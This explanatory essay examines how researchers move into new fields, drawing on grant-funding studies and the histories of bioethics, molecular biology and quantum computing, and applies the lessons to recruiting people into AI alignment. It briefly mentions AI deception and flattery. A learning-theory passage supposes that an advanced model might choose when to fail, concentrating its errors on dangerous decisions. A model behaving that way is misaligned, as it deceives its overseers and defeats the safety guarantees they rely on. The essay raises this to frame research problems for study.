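# What draws researchers into new fields, and what it implies for AI alignment

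## How researchers enter a new field, and why alignment seeks them

Scientific fields grow by training students and by attracting people with careers in other fields. Most established researchers stay close to the subject they trained in, but some fields have filled quickly with people from elsewhere. Physicists, for instance, helped found molecular biology in the mid-twentieth century. Sociologists, economists and historians have studied what causes these moves. Their findings are relevant to anyone who wants more research on a neglected problem, since money achieves little without people able to do the work. AI alignment is one such problem, and the field is still young and has few researchers.

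### The field and its size

Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, adds that such systems should remain under human oversight and control. Aligning a weak system is manageable because a person can read its answers and mark the bad ones, and the developer can train the system on those marks. Alignment becomes harder when the work is too long or too difficult for any person to judge, because an answer that only looks right then gets the same mark as one that is right. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic thought most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

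Researchers disagree about what alignment covers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes two communities that both ask for more investment in it. Safety researchers mean work on deceptive systems and risks to human survival, while ethics researchers mean work on present harms and the reproduction of social bias. The UK institute recruits outsiders mainly to work on the safety researchers' concerns.

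Much of the work takes place outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies increasingly do safety research themselves, alongside non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which have more resources than a university group and move faster. Governments also do this research. The UK institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as the largest government team in the world for AI safety and security research. Some of the work still happens at universities, led by individual professors or based in centres such as the one the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley.

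*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count posted on an online forum, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Fewer work on alignment itself, because the 600 include people in computer security, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do). The author looked through the websites, LinkedIn pages and publications of about 70 organisations, then guessed each figure. The count omits part-time researchers, such as a professor who spends a third of her time on alignment. It is still good enough to show that the field has hundreds of full-time researchers, not tens of thousands. Olson (2026), in the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on safety at the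 leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Some employers report that people are now harder to find than money. Beth Barnes heads METR, a non-profit with 35 staff that measures the abilities of AI models. According to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the funds to become many times larger but could not find the researchers, even with salaries of up to $503,000. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), a search for machine-learning specialists inside consulting firms, starts from the same premise. But many people want to enter the field. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold over three years. The shortage is therefore probably of people who can already run a research project without much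 supervision, and universities employ many such people.

### Which outsiders, and why

*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the clearest statement of whom the field wants. The team sketches the full argument a developer would need to make to show that a system is safe, and looks for the steps that nobody can yet support. It expects many of these gaps to be well-defined problems within existing disciplines, and it wants to pay specialists outside alignment to solve them. Restating a field's problem to fit another discipline's methods or interests is called reframing.

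Debate, one of the methods the team studies, gives an idea of how this works. In its basic form, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. The method is useful only if honesty is the winning strategy, and several disciplines have something to contribute on whether it is:

- A dishonest debater may be able to build, fairly quickly, an argument whose flaw an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to expose. Complexity theorists study gaps of this kind between the cost of producing a claim and the cost of checking it.
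- Honesty may be the best strategy in the game and training may still fail to reach it. Game theorists can work out the equilibria, the states in which no player gains by changing strategy, and learning theorists can ask when a training process arrives at one.
- Human judges may be wrong in regular, predictable ways that a debater could exploit. Cognitive scientists know how to measure such errors.

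The institute looks to economists for a related reason. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, proposes treating AI systems as strategic agents and asking which incentives would lead them to behave acceptably. The alignment team also wants people who can build datasets and run experiments on human subjects. It believes the problems already on its list could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment. That estimate comes from a body that recruits and funds theorists, and it concerns how many open questions there are, not how much the answers would improve safety. The institute has since backed the idea with *The Alignment Project*, a fund for researchers in many disciplines.

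AI systems have begun to do part of this research, which complicates the case for recruitment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked on reducing known faults such as deception and flattery, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Each fault already had a benchmark (a public task with fixed data and a scoring rule for comparing methods), which gave the agents a score to improve. Much of what the UK institute wants from theorists has no such score, so automation may make some newcomers redundant and others more valuable.

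### What a researcher weighs before moving

A complexity theorist with ten years of published work who is invited to work on debate has to learn enough about language models to tell which theorems would be useful, and those months of reading produce no papers. Only part of her reputation will carry over, because the new field's referees are not the people who admire her results and may never have heard of her. Her first papers in the field may have less impact than her earlier work, a drop that researchers call the pivot penalty. If she has no permanent post, all this happens while a university is counting her publications. A student has to learn most of the same material but has no reputation to lose.

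Moving into alignment has drawbacks of its own. Companies control the most advanced models, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that work without access to them can feel less relevant. Many alignment researchers publish on preprint servers or on a web forum because conferences are too slow for them, but this does little to help someone whose next employer wants peer-reviewed papers. The field also carried a stigma, and Krueger said most academics regarded it as "very fringe" until quite recently. That stigma has lessened, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a very hot topic in computer science departments today.

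Despite these drawbacks, researchers may enter a new field for money, credit, interest or importance. The money may come as a grant or a salary, and the differences can be large. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Credit can be easier to earn where few people have worked, because the basic results have yet to be found. Some researchers find the questions more interesting than their old ones, and some believe the outcome matters more than anything else they could study. These rewards depend partly on how many others join, because a new field has few referees, jobs or readers until enough researchers arrive. Each researcher may therefore wait for the rest.

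Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that staying put is worth 10 units to the theorist, success in alignment 16, and a failed attempt followed by a return to her old field 6. Learning the new subject costs 1 unit either way. If *p* is her chance of success, she gains by moving when

16*p* + 6(1 − *p*) − 1 > 10,

that is, when *p* is above 0.5. A grant that covers the cost of learning lowers the threshold to 0.4. A clearly stated problem leaves the threshold where it was and raises *p*, because she can see in advance whether her methods apply. A promise that her department will still value her if she fails raises the 6. Anything of this sort that a funder, an institution or a research community can do to bring people into a field is a lever, and much of the disagreement about recruitment concerns which of these quantities is the obstacle.

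She also has the easier option of continuing her existing research and adding a paragraph on AI safety to the introduction. This takes almost no extra work, and if funders and conferences favour the new topic, she gets some of the benefit.

### Why a growing count of papers may mislead

A field's paper count can rise for four reasons. Beginners may start their research careers in the field. Movers, who have an established record in another field, may take up new work in this one. People already in the field may publish more. Researchers may also relabel existing research, describing it in the new field's terms without changing its content.

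Imagine a field that goes from 100 papers a year to 200 in five years. For simplicity every paper has one author.

| Source of papers | People in year 5 | Papers in year 1 | Papers in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers already in the field | 50 | 100 | 130 |
| Relabelled work from a neighbouring field | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Beginners | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Movers | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 100 | 200 |

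The field has doubled, but only five people have changed what they study, and they account for a tenth of the additional papers. A publication database would overstate the change, because it would show 25 established researchers from other fields publishing in this one for the first time. Twenty of them are doing the same work as before, which could be discovered only by comparing their new papers with their old ones.

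Critics of growth fear dilution, a fall in the share of a field's work that addresses its founding problem. In the same figures, that share has fallen from 100% to 80% if all the original papers addressed the founding problem and the relabelled ones do not. But the number of papers on the problem has risen from 100 to 160, so dilution alone does not prove that a field has lost anything. Dilution does harm if the other papers take up money, referees or students that the founding problem would otherwise have had.

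Actual counts of AI safety papers can be read in all these ways. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify the papers accepted at ten conferences, and found that the number on safety rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so the share rose less steeply, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Their definition of safety, which they call a design decision, includes interpretability and protection against misuse as well as alignment. The model was given only titles and abstracts, so old work introduced in a new way could be counted as safety. The totals also do not track individual careers, so they cannot distinguish researchers who moved from another field from those just starting out.

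### How to find out what brought people in

Researchers often use matched comparisons to isolate the effect of an event such as a grant. They match people or topics that experienced the event with similar ones that didn't, and track both groups from before the event to after it. For example, suppose grant winners go from one paper a year on the funder's topic to four, while similar researchers without the grant go from one to three. Output rose by two papers a year even without the grant, so the comparison attributes only one of the winners' three additional papers to it. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the grant. Applicants may have already decided to study the topic, and publication records don't show that decision.

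Natural experiments deal with this better, because chance or an outside event sorts researchers into groups. When a funder ranks its applicants and funds those above a cutoff, the people just above and just below it hardly differ, so a later gap between them is probably due to the money. But the finding applies with confidence only to applicants near the cutoff, and it leaves out everyone who never thought of applying. Emergencies such as an epidemic can also serve as natural experiments, but they change funding, publicity and how important the field seems at the same time.

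Surveys can reach people whom publication records miss, including those who considered a move but stayed where they were, and can include questions about motives. But respondents may prefer to cite the importance of a problem rather than the salary, and they can say yes to a hypothetical grant without committing to anything. Histories of particular fields give the order of events, and letters or interviews may show who persuaded whom. But even a very good history covers one case, usually with several factors at work, and nobody can rerun it with one of them removed.

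Histories are also biased because people mostly write them about fields that succeeded. Suppose twenty young fields each set up a prize and three flourish. If only those three have their histories written, a reader might conclude that prizes build fields, without learning that the seventeen failures had prizes too. Comparing successful fields with failed or stagnant ones would help correct this bias, but it requires records of the fields that did poorly. Evidence from older sciences also applies imperfectly to alignment, where private companies have the best equipment and can outbid universities for staff.

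### Five views on recruitment

Those who have thought about bringing academics into alignment disagree about what keeps them away. Some think researchers follow funding, so targeted grants, restricted to topics the funder names, will draw them in. Others think academics stay away because they lack problems they can recognise and solve, and would state such problems clearly and reward the answers. Supporters of benchmarks, data and shared tools want to turn the field's abstract worries into measurable tasks that an outsider can start on, a case made in the UK AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*. A more sceptical group expects little from established professors and would rather train beginners, through fellowships like the four that Garg surveys in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), and hire specialists directly for the skills that are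 missing. A final group opposes growth for its own sake. They want to keep alignment narrowly defined, because a field that broadens its subject to attract people may produce many more papers but little more work on its original problem.

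## The case for paying researchers to change subject

The most direct way to bring people into a field is to pay them to work in it. Most professors must raise the money for their own assistants and equipment, so a funder that pays only for work on a chosen topic gives them a reason to take it up. Such targeted grants have become a larger part of research funding in recent decades, according to *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder of medical research, offers many of them through requests for applications, in which its staff describe the research they want, set money aside for it, and invite scientists to compete. The UK institute's Alignment Project applies the same idea to alignment.

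Supporters of these calls argue that some subjects would go unstudied without them. *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years*, a 2026 essay by a former NIH official, gives the example of rare diseases, which few investigators will propose to study unless the agency signals its interest and reserves money. Targeted calls can also be fast. NIH issued emergency ones within weeks of the appearance of COVID-19. The official wrote the essay in protest because the agency had published only 14 announcements that year.

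### How philanthropists built bioethics

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving) was becoming interested in the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. To learn what a funder could do for such a field, Luke Muehlhauser looked at how philanthropists had helped other fields grow. His report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), concludes that funders have tried most of the obvious methods and that these often work. For academic fields, the methods include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals. Muehlhauser formed this impression from reading histories and did not calculate a success rate. He also chose cases partly because good sources existed, which favours fields that did well. He did include two fields that struggled, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Their advocates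 courted the public before they had done much science and disparaged researchers in neighbouring disciplines, and the resulting hostility may have stunted both fields.

The case he studied most closely is bioethics. Until the 1960s American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics and treated it mainly as a matter of competent care. Then heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that competence alone could not answer, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors regarded these questions as a distraction from medicine. Theologians and philosophers took up the questions instead, and foundations paid many of them to do so full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation gave much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, the first major institute on the subject, which hired researchers,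 ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

When government commissions and courts needed experts on medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, these were the people available. Two of the field's most influential texts, the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, came from early staff of the Kennedy Institute. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, the share requiring one was 84%. Since doctors had written no textbooks for such a course, students learned the bioethicists' version of the subject.

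The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, whom Muehlhauser quotes, think it highly likely that bioethics would have failed at the start without money from foundations and federal agencies. But the historian Robert Baker points out that the American Medical Association left ethics to each doctor's conscience from 1903 until the 1970s, so legislators and judges had no professional body to turn to. Money had not created that gap. European countries had the same new treatments, but their medical associations kept their authority, and bioethicists there remained marginal. When Dutch doctors negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities, bioethicists had no part in any major decision.

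Both accounts can be true. The foundations made sure somebody was ready to fill the vacancy, and the vacancy gave the new field its influence. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did the obvious things and got lucky. He also warns that his summary, which rests on a few published histories, could be substantially wrong.

### Warren Weaver's bet on molecular biology

Warren Weaver, an applied mathematician, took over the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932. He had seen the tools of physics transform chemistry and thought they could do the same for biology, whose main instrument was still the optical microscope. According to FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research and development, Weaver put about 80% of the division's budget into this area for roughly two decades. The field had no name until he called it molecular biology in 1938. Many of the early experiments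 failed, and in 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard was still wondering whether the field was too risky to enter. By 1965 molecular biology had earned 18 Nobel Prizes, 15 of them for people the foundation had funded, on average about twenty years before the prize.

FreakTakes considers Weaver the greatest scientific grant-maker of all time. The prizes are good evidence that he picked able people early, but weaker evidence that his money created the field, because few other funders supported such work in the 1930s and a promising scientist was likely to get a Rockefeller grant anyway. Personal recruitment also drew people in. FreakTakes credits Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, and Salvador Luria with recruiting young scientists one at a time over many years.

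Historians have argued about the foundation's part since the 1970s. Robert Kohler portrayed Weaver as a new kind of manager, who chose projects himself and used grants to carry the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. In 1982 Pnina Abir-Am argued that the foundation had received too much credit. She thought the programme mostly moved techniques from the physical sciences into biology laboratories and gave physicists and chemists authority over biological questions. She also thought it passed over a more original plan, by a group around the biochemist Joseph Needham, for an institute at Cambridge. Other historians disputed her reading. Even on her account the money changed what biologists could do, but a funder that backs techniques it already trusts may miss better ideas.

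### What a change of direction costs

Neither history shows how much it takes to move a typical scientist. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated this from NIH's requests for applications. He paired each request with each of the roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which gave some 20 million pairs. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800.

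For each pair he needed to know how far the call lay from the scientist's past work. He compared the text of the call with her earlier papers, using a formula with which the US National Library of Medicine finds related articles. For two documents *a* and *b*, it adds up a score over every topic *j*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ *λ*(*j*, *a*) × *λ*(*j*, *b*) ÷ *f*(*j*)

Here *λ* rises with the number of times the topic occurs in a document, and *f* is the topic's frequency across all documents. Two texts therefore score highly when both mention rare topics often. If both texts mention two topics equally often, a topic found in one document in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the score as a topic found in one in 100. In the estimates below, a scientist's similarity to a call is the score of her highest-scoring paper from the previous five years.

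Myers then modelled the decision to apply. A scientist's chance of applying should rise with similarity and with the purse, the total sum on offer, and fall with the number of rivals she expects. Since these expectations can't be observed, Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and the features of the call, then used the sum of everyone else's chances as the number of rivals that scientist expected. A larger purse also attracts rivals, who deter some applicants, so leaving rivals out of the model understates the purse's effect. Including them raises the estimated effect by nearly three quarters.

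On average, a scientist's chance of applying to a given call was 5.47 in 10,000. The model gives these effects for a rise of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a quantity varies:

| Rise of one standard deviation in | Effect on the chance of applying, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Similarity to past work | +17.5 |
| Purse | +4.11 |

Dividing one effect by the other gives the price of a change of direction. Suppose two calls differ only in that one lies a standard deviation further from a scientist's past work. The nearer call has an advantage of 17.5 in 10,000, and every standard deviation of extra purse wins back 4.11. To attract her equally, the more distant call needs a purse that is larger by

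17.5 ÷ 4.11 ≈ 4.3 standard deviations.

Myers also ran the model on logarithms, where the ratio of the coefficients compares percentage changes and is easier to convert to money. The coefficients are 10.9 for similarity and 6.99 for the purse, so a call half as similar to a researcher's work needs a purse about 2.9 times as large (2 to the power 10.9/6.99). This factor is rough because the logarithmic version estimates the effect of similarity much less precisely.

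Myers calculates that scientists value one standard deviation of similarity as much as a fourfold rise in expected NIH funding. Yet a standard deviation is a small distance. For a virologist whose latest project tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is about the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine and next testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, both also in monkeys. The abstract of a 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of such a change at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure and calls the sum substantial.

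Similarity also matters most at the very top of the scale. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. A bigger budget will therefore do little to attract scientists whose work is far from the topic. A funder would probably gain more by finding the part of its problem closest to what they already do, so the result supports reframing the problem as much as it supports spending more money.

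The price of getting a researcher to change subject may be lower in alignment than in medicine. Biomedical scientists depend on equipment that often costs more than $100,000 an item, whereas a complexity theorist who takes up debate needs to buy almost nothing. She would still have to learn the subject and give up questions she prefers, which Myers's estimate also takes into account. That estimate may be somewhat high even for medicine. NIH staff told Myers that they use funding calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. If scientists avoid those topics for reasons other than how far they are from their own work, the estimate will understate how much money attracts them.

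### Whether grantees stay

The change of direction that a grant encourages may not last. Myers also found, according to *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), that winners of targeted NIH grants at first published papers close to what the call had asked for, but that their work moved away from it again after a few years. Madsen and Nielsen (2024) found something similar among about 10,000 grant holders in British physics, engineering and bioscience, according to a summary reposted by Knowledge Pixels. Scientists with thematic grants, which were for work on a set topic, changed their interests slightly more than comparable scientists who had proposed their own projects. Both groups tended to return to their original interests when the money ran out.

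Mancuso and Broström also tested whether winning a grant affected how scientists moved towards its topic. For 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018, they measured how closely each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call. In a matched comparison, applicants moved towards the topic more than similar scientists who could have applied but didn't. But winners and losers did not differ significantly in how fast they moved, and differences in how much they published did not explain this.

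One possible reason is that applicants read about the topic, find collaborators and work out a project in order to apply, and some of those who lose then find other money or carry out a smaller version. Ayoubi and colleagues (2019), whom Mancuso and Broström cite, give this some support. They followed 775 applicants to a Swiss scheme for interdisciplinary research and found that both winners and losers increased their output more than similar scientists who had not applied.

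The Swedish applicants may also have decided to study the topic before they applied, and matching on past papers cannot rule this out. If so, the call led hardly anyone to change subject. But if applying itself draws people in, a funder's well-designed call can influence many more researchers than it pays for, though unsuccessful applicants spend weeks on their proposals.

Even researchers who win grants have a good deal of freedom in what they study once they have the money. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, based on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, reports that changes of direction between grant and publication are common, and that luck, failure and curiosity all play a part. A grant of a few years may still be worthwhile to a funder who wants a particular question answered. But a funder who wants to build a field needs researchers who stay,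 and Weaver kept up his funding for about twenty years.

### Why targeted grants may still be worth the money

NIH pays extra for targeted research. When Myers compared awards to the same scientist, those from targeted calls were about 22% larger in the first year and 12% larger over the life of the grant. But the calls also seem to attract productive people. Before applying, applicants to targeted calls and to open competitions had published almost equally, with about 17 papers each as first or last author. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published an average of 10.3 such papers, 14% more than the 9.0 published by applicants to open competitions. On these figures, the cost per paper is about the same. The comparison is crude because the averages include people who did not win, but from a fuller analysis Myers concludes that more productive applicants may more than make up for the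 higher cost.

This result supports targeted grants less than it may appear to. Mancuso and Broström attribute the additional papers to the kinds of science and scientist that the calls attract, not to how the grants work. Those scientists also tend to have already worked on something close to the topic, so NIH may be getting good value without drawing researchers far from their earlier work.

Other studies are less favourable. Carayol and Lanoë (2017), as Mancuso and Broström report, compared open and thematic calls from a French funding agency. Work from the open calls received more citations, although scientists with thematic grants gained a wider circle of co-authors. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* suggests that targeted funding could lead to less influential work when it pulls researchers away from familiar areas. It supports the view that the best way to promote a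 topic is to fund the people already working on it. In alignment, where METR already finds researchers scarcer than money, funders who followed that advice would soon run out of people to support.

### Larger grants and longer ones

Funders can also change the size and length of a grant, and many hope that more generous terms will encourage scientists to try something new. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this in a survey of 4,175 American professors. Each professor imagined receiving a grant to spend on any research project, with a randomly assigned value between $100,000 and $2 million and a randomly assigned length between two and ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes it would let them make. Most chose enlarging ongoing projects (61%) or taking on riskier ones (53%), and only 33% chose projects less related to their current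 work.

Professors who imagined a large grant were more likely to expand their existing work, and less likely to explore new directions, than those who imagined a small one. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure and could fail without losing their jobs. These effects were small. If a funder made its grants 15% to 30% larger or longer, which is about as much as most could manage, the share of professors choosing any given strategy would change by one or two percentage points.

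The professors also cared much more about a grant's amount than its duration. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant of amount *A* and duration *D* is proportional to *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ), and they estimated γ at about 0.8. A 1% increase in the amount is then worth four times as much as a 1% increase in the duration. Someone with these preferences would value $1 million over five years the same as about $955,000 over six. On average, the respondents would give up about $50,000 for an extra year.

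Only 3.3% of the professors invited completed the survey, although they resembled the others in funding and publications. The money was also hypothetical, and they may have chosen differently with real grants. Still, the answers fit what Myers found in real applications. A funder that gives professors unrestricted money and hopes they will move to a neglected subject will mostly get more of their existing research. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do with the money.

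### Programmes for outsiders

Some programmes pair newcomers with people who already know the subject, so that the newcomers have less to learn alone. In 2009 the US National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, set up twelve Physical Sciences-Oncology Centers, each led by a physical scientist who worked with cancer researchers, who supplied the biology. Basner and colleagues evaluated the programme in 2013 by comparing publications from before and after the award, and found that the investigators had begun to write more papers with people from other disciplines. This is not surprising, because the institute was paying them to do so. The increase shows that the partnerships produced papers, but not that the physical scientists would have stayed away from cancer research without the centres, or that they continued with it when the funding ended.

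NIH tried a cheaper approach for Alzheimer's disease. From 2018 it offered supplementary funding to scientists who held NIH grants on other subjects and were willing to add some work on Alzheimer's. A specialist in the blood vessels of the heart, for instance, might examine vessels in the brain. She keeps her laboratory, staff and original grant, so she loses little if the new work fails, and the agency reaches people who would not have applied to an ordinary call for Alzheimer's research. But she could also meet the terms with a minor addition to an otherwise unchanged project.

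Established scientists may need much more than a supplement before they leave a field altogether. The Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* complains that the K18, an existing NIH award with a similar purpose, offers about $40,000 to people who often hold grants worth a million dollars. It proposes substantial "field-shift" grants for senior scientists who start work in an entirely new area. NIH would first check whether their old field could manage without them, and for a time the recipients could not write, review or supervise grants in that field. The call for larger grants does not necessarily contradict the survey, in which smaller grants favoured new directions, because the professors there were choosing what to add to a career they would keep. A small grant can pay for a side project, but a scientist who gives up her old field also gives up the grants that came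 with it.

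## The case for stating clear problems and rewarding answers

A theorist who could easily get funding may still see nothing in alignment that she knows how to work on. Geoffrey Irving thinks this keeps many people out of the field. In October 2025, as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, he gave a talk that Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving argued that researchers are "motivated by well-posed problems" and that the field should state its own properly. A problem is well posed if people who have never met would agree on what is given, what is wanted and whether someone has found it.

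### Problems in each discipline's own language

Irving admits that alignment can frustrate people from older fields because its main concepts are still vague and it is often unclear how a line of research would make any AI system safer. He proposes stating each problem concretely, in the terms of the discipline that might solve it, and explaining what the formal version captures and misses. He hopes this will bring in new ideas as well as more people. He estimates that the whole field has put in only a few thousand person-years, most of them on a handful of approaches, so an outsider may have a better chance of finding something important than in a mature science. He points to public-key cryptography, which rests on a few core ideas, chiefly that some mathematical operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse.

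The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has written problems for several disciplines. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* asks theorists when a method in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones would have desirable equilibria. Much work on debate treats an agent's limited rationality as limited computing power, and the institute asks economists what other models of limited rationality would imply.

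An example from learning theory shows why it matters to say what a formal version of a problem misses. Standard theory treats a system's rare failures as random, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that a sufficiently advanced model might choose when to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system gets one decision in 100,000 wrong, and that an error would be dangerous in one decision in 100,000. If the errors are random, a dangerous error occurs once in 10 billion decisions. If the system can choose its errors, they may all fall on dangerous decisions, so a dangerous error could occur once in 100,000 decisions. A theorist could prove the same error rate in both cases, but her theorem would be far less useful in the second, and she would want to know that before spending a year on it.

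Irving thinks alignment needs more simplified models, as long as somebody then checks in an AI company whether the insight holds for real systems. But good problem statements take work, and some areas have more of them than others. UK AISI acknowledges that its list is more detailed on debate and related methods of supervision than on other areas. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, has been recruiting postdoctoral researchers to work on alignment, and in *Theory and AI Alignment* he appeals for problems that they could solve. His appeal suggests that many of the problems on UK AISI's list are not yet in a form that a theorist can start working on.

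UK AISI offered grants along with its problems, and it counted more than 800 applications to the first round of the Alignment Project. Because the two were offered together, we can't tell how much each attracted applicants. Quantum computing is a better test, because a single result transformed the field before it had much dedicated funding.

### Quantum computing before and after Shor

A quantum computer stores information in the states of objects such as single atoms, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. The physicist Richard Feynman proposed the idea in 1981 as a way of simulating nature, and challenged computer scientists to work out what such machines could do. In 1985 David Deutsch formally defined a quantum computer and asked whether it might also be better at problems unrelated to quantum physics, as Preskill (2021) recounts in *Quantum computing 40 years later*. Hardly anyone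 took up these questions, even though they were interesting and came from eminent people. *Bibliometric analysis of topic structure in quantum computation and quantum algorithm research* (Ichikawa, 2022) found only three papers from 1985 in a large publication database, and very few from each year after that until 1993.

Peter Shor, then a mathematician at Bell Labs, nearly entered the field in the late 1980s, when he heard a talk on quantum cryptography that ended with the open problem of proving a certain scheme secure. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) recalls that the problem intrigued him, but he gave up because he could not see how to turn quantum mechanics into mathematics in which such a proof would be possible. In 2000, when he knew the field well, he and John Preskill found a simple proof. Shor's obstacle was very close to the one Irving describes, since he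 had the ability and the interest but not a version of the problem that he could start on.

Shor came back to the subject in 1992 after a talk by Umesh Vazirani, who described a problem that quantum computers seemed to solve faster than ordinary ones. Shor thought the problem contrived and began looking for a real one. He made little progress until he read a paper by Daniel Simon, who had shown that a quantum computer could very quickly find the hidden period of a certain function, the interval at which its values repeat. Simon's problem was artificial too, and a leading conference rejected the paper even though Shor, who sat on its committee, argued for it. But Shor knew that some famous problems in cryptography also involved periods.

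One of these is factoring, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to give a larger one. To factor 15, you can take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in that order, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. The numbers on either side of 49 reveal the factors of 15, because 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5. The same method works for much larger numbers, but the period is then far too long for an ordinary computer to find. In April 1994 Shor showed that a quantum computer could find it efficiently. Much of the encryption on the internet depended on nobody being able to factor such large numbers.

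Vazirani heard a rumour and telephoned within days. By August the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was hosting a workshop on the subject, and a small series of meetings in Turin grew every year until its villa was too small. Ichikawa's count of papers starts to climb in 1994. *L'ordinateur quantique*, a Swiss report from 2000, found 210 papers published in 1999 on a subject that had barely existed five years earlier. Neighbouring subjects also grew rapidly. According to *Quantum technology 2.0* (2021), the yearly number of papers on quantum computing, communication and measurement together rose 42-fold between 1991 and 2010, while the number in all of science roughly doubled.

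Many of the people who came were atomic physicists, who needed the result explained in their own terms. Artur Ekert, a physicist at Oxford, did much of the explaining. He helped write a paper on the algorithm for physicists and spoke at their conference in Boulder, Colorado, in the summer of 1994, where he ended by asking the audience how anyone might build such a machine. Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller, who were in the audience, already studied single ions (electrically charged atoms) held in traps, and knew how to store information in one and read it out. Cirac (2024) says in *Thirty Years of Ion-Trap Computing* that they still needed a way to make two ions interact. They found one within months.

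David Wineland's group at NIST had suitable equipment from building atomic clocks. According to NIST, Wineland's reaction to the Cirac and Zoller proposal was "Hey, this is great! We can do this." In December 1995 he and Christopher Monroe announced the first logic gate made from individual quantum bits. Ekert's talk had brought the problem to both groups, and neither had to move far from its earlier work. This fits Myers's finding that scientists are much more likely to apply for funding close to what they already do.

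Researchers entered quantum computing even though many experts thought a quantum computer was impossible. A computation of a billion steps seemed to require each step to be accurate to one part in a billion, and the usual ways of correcting errors rely on copying information, which quantum mechanics forbids for unknown states. Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called quantum computing the experimenter's nightmare. Shor told Physics Today, in *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm*, that for the first few years everybody was convinced it could not be done. But correcting errors was a clear problem, and it drew in more theorists. Shor found the first quantum error-correcting codes, and by the end of 1996, Preskill notes, theorists had proved that large quantum computers could work in principle if errors were rare enough and not too closely linked.

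Money also played a part. Governments have an obvious interest in breaking codes. According to MeriTalk, the research director of the US National Security Agency said the agency had funded hundreds if not thousands of doctoral students in quantum and related fields since the 1990s. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment date the US government's first public call for research proposals to 1996, after Cirac, Zoller and Wineland's group had entered the field. Shor's algorithm probably brought the first newcomers and then persuaded funders to pay for many of the later ones. *A Re-evaluation of Shor's Algorithm* quotes a group of researchers who wrote, just before the discovery, that an efficient factoring algorithm would be a good way to raise money for building a quantum computer.

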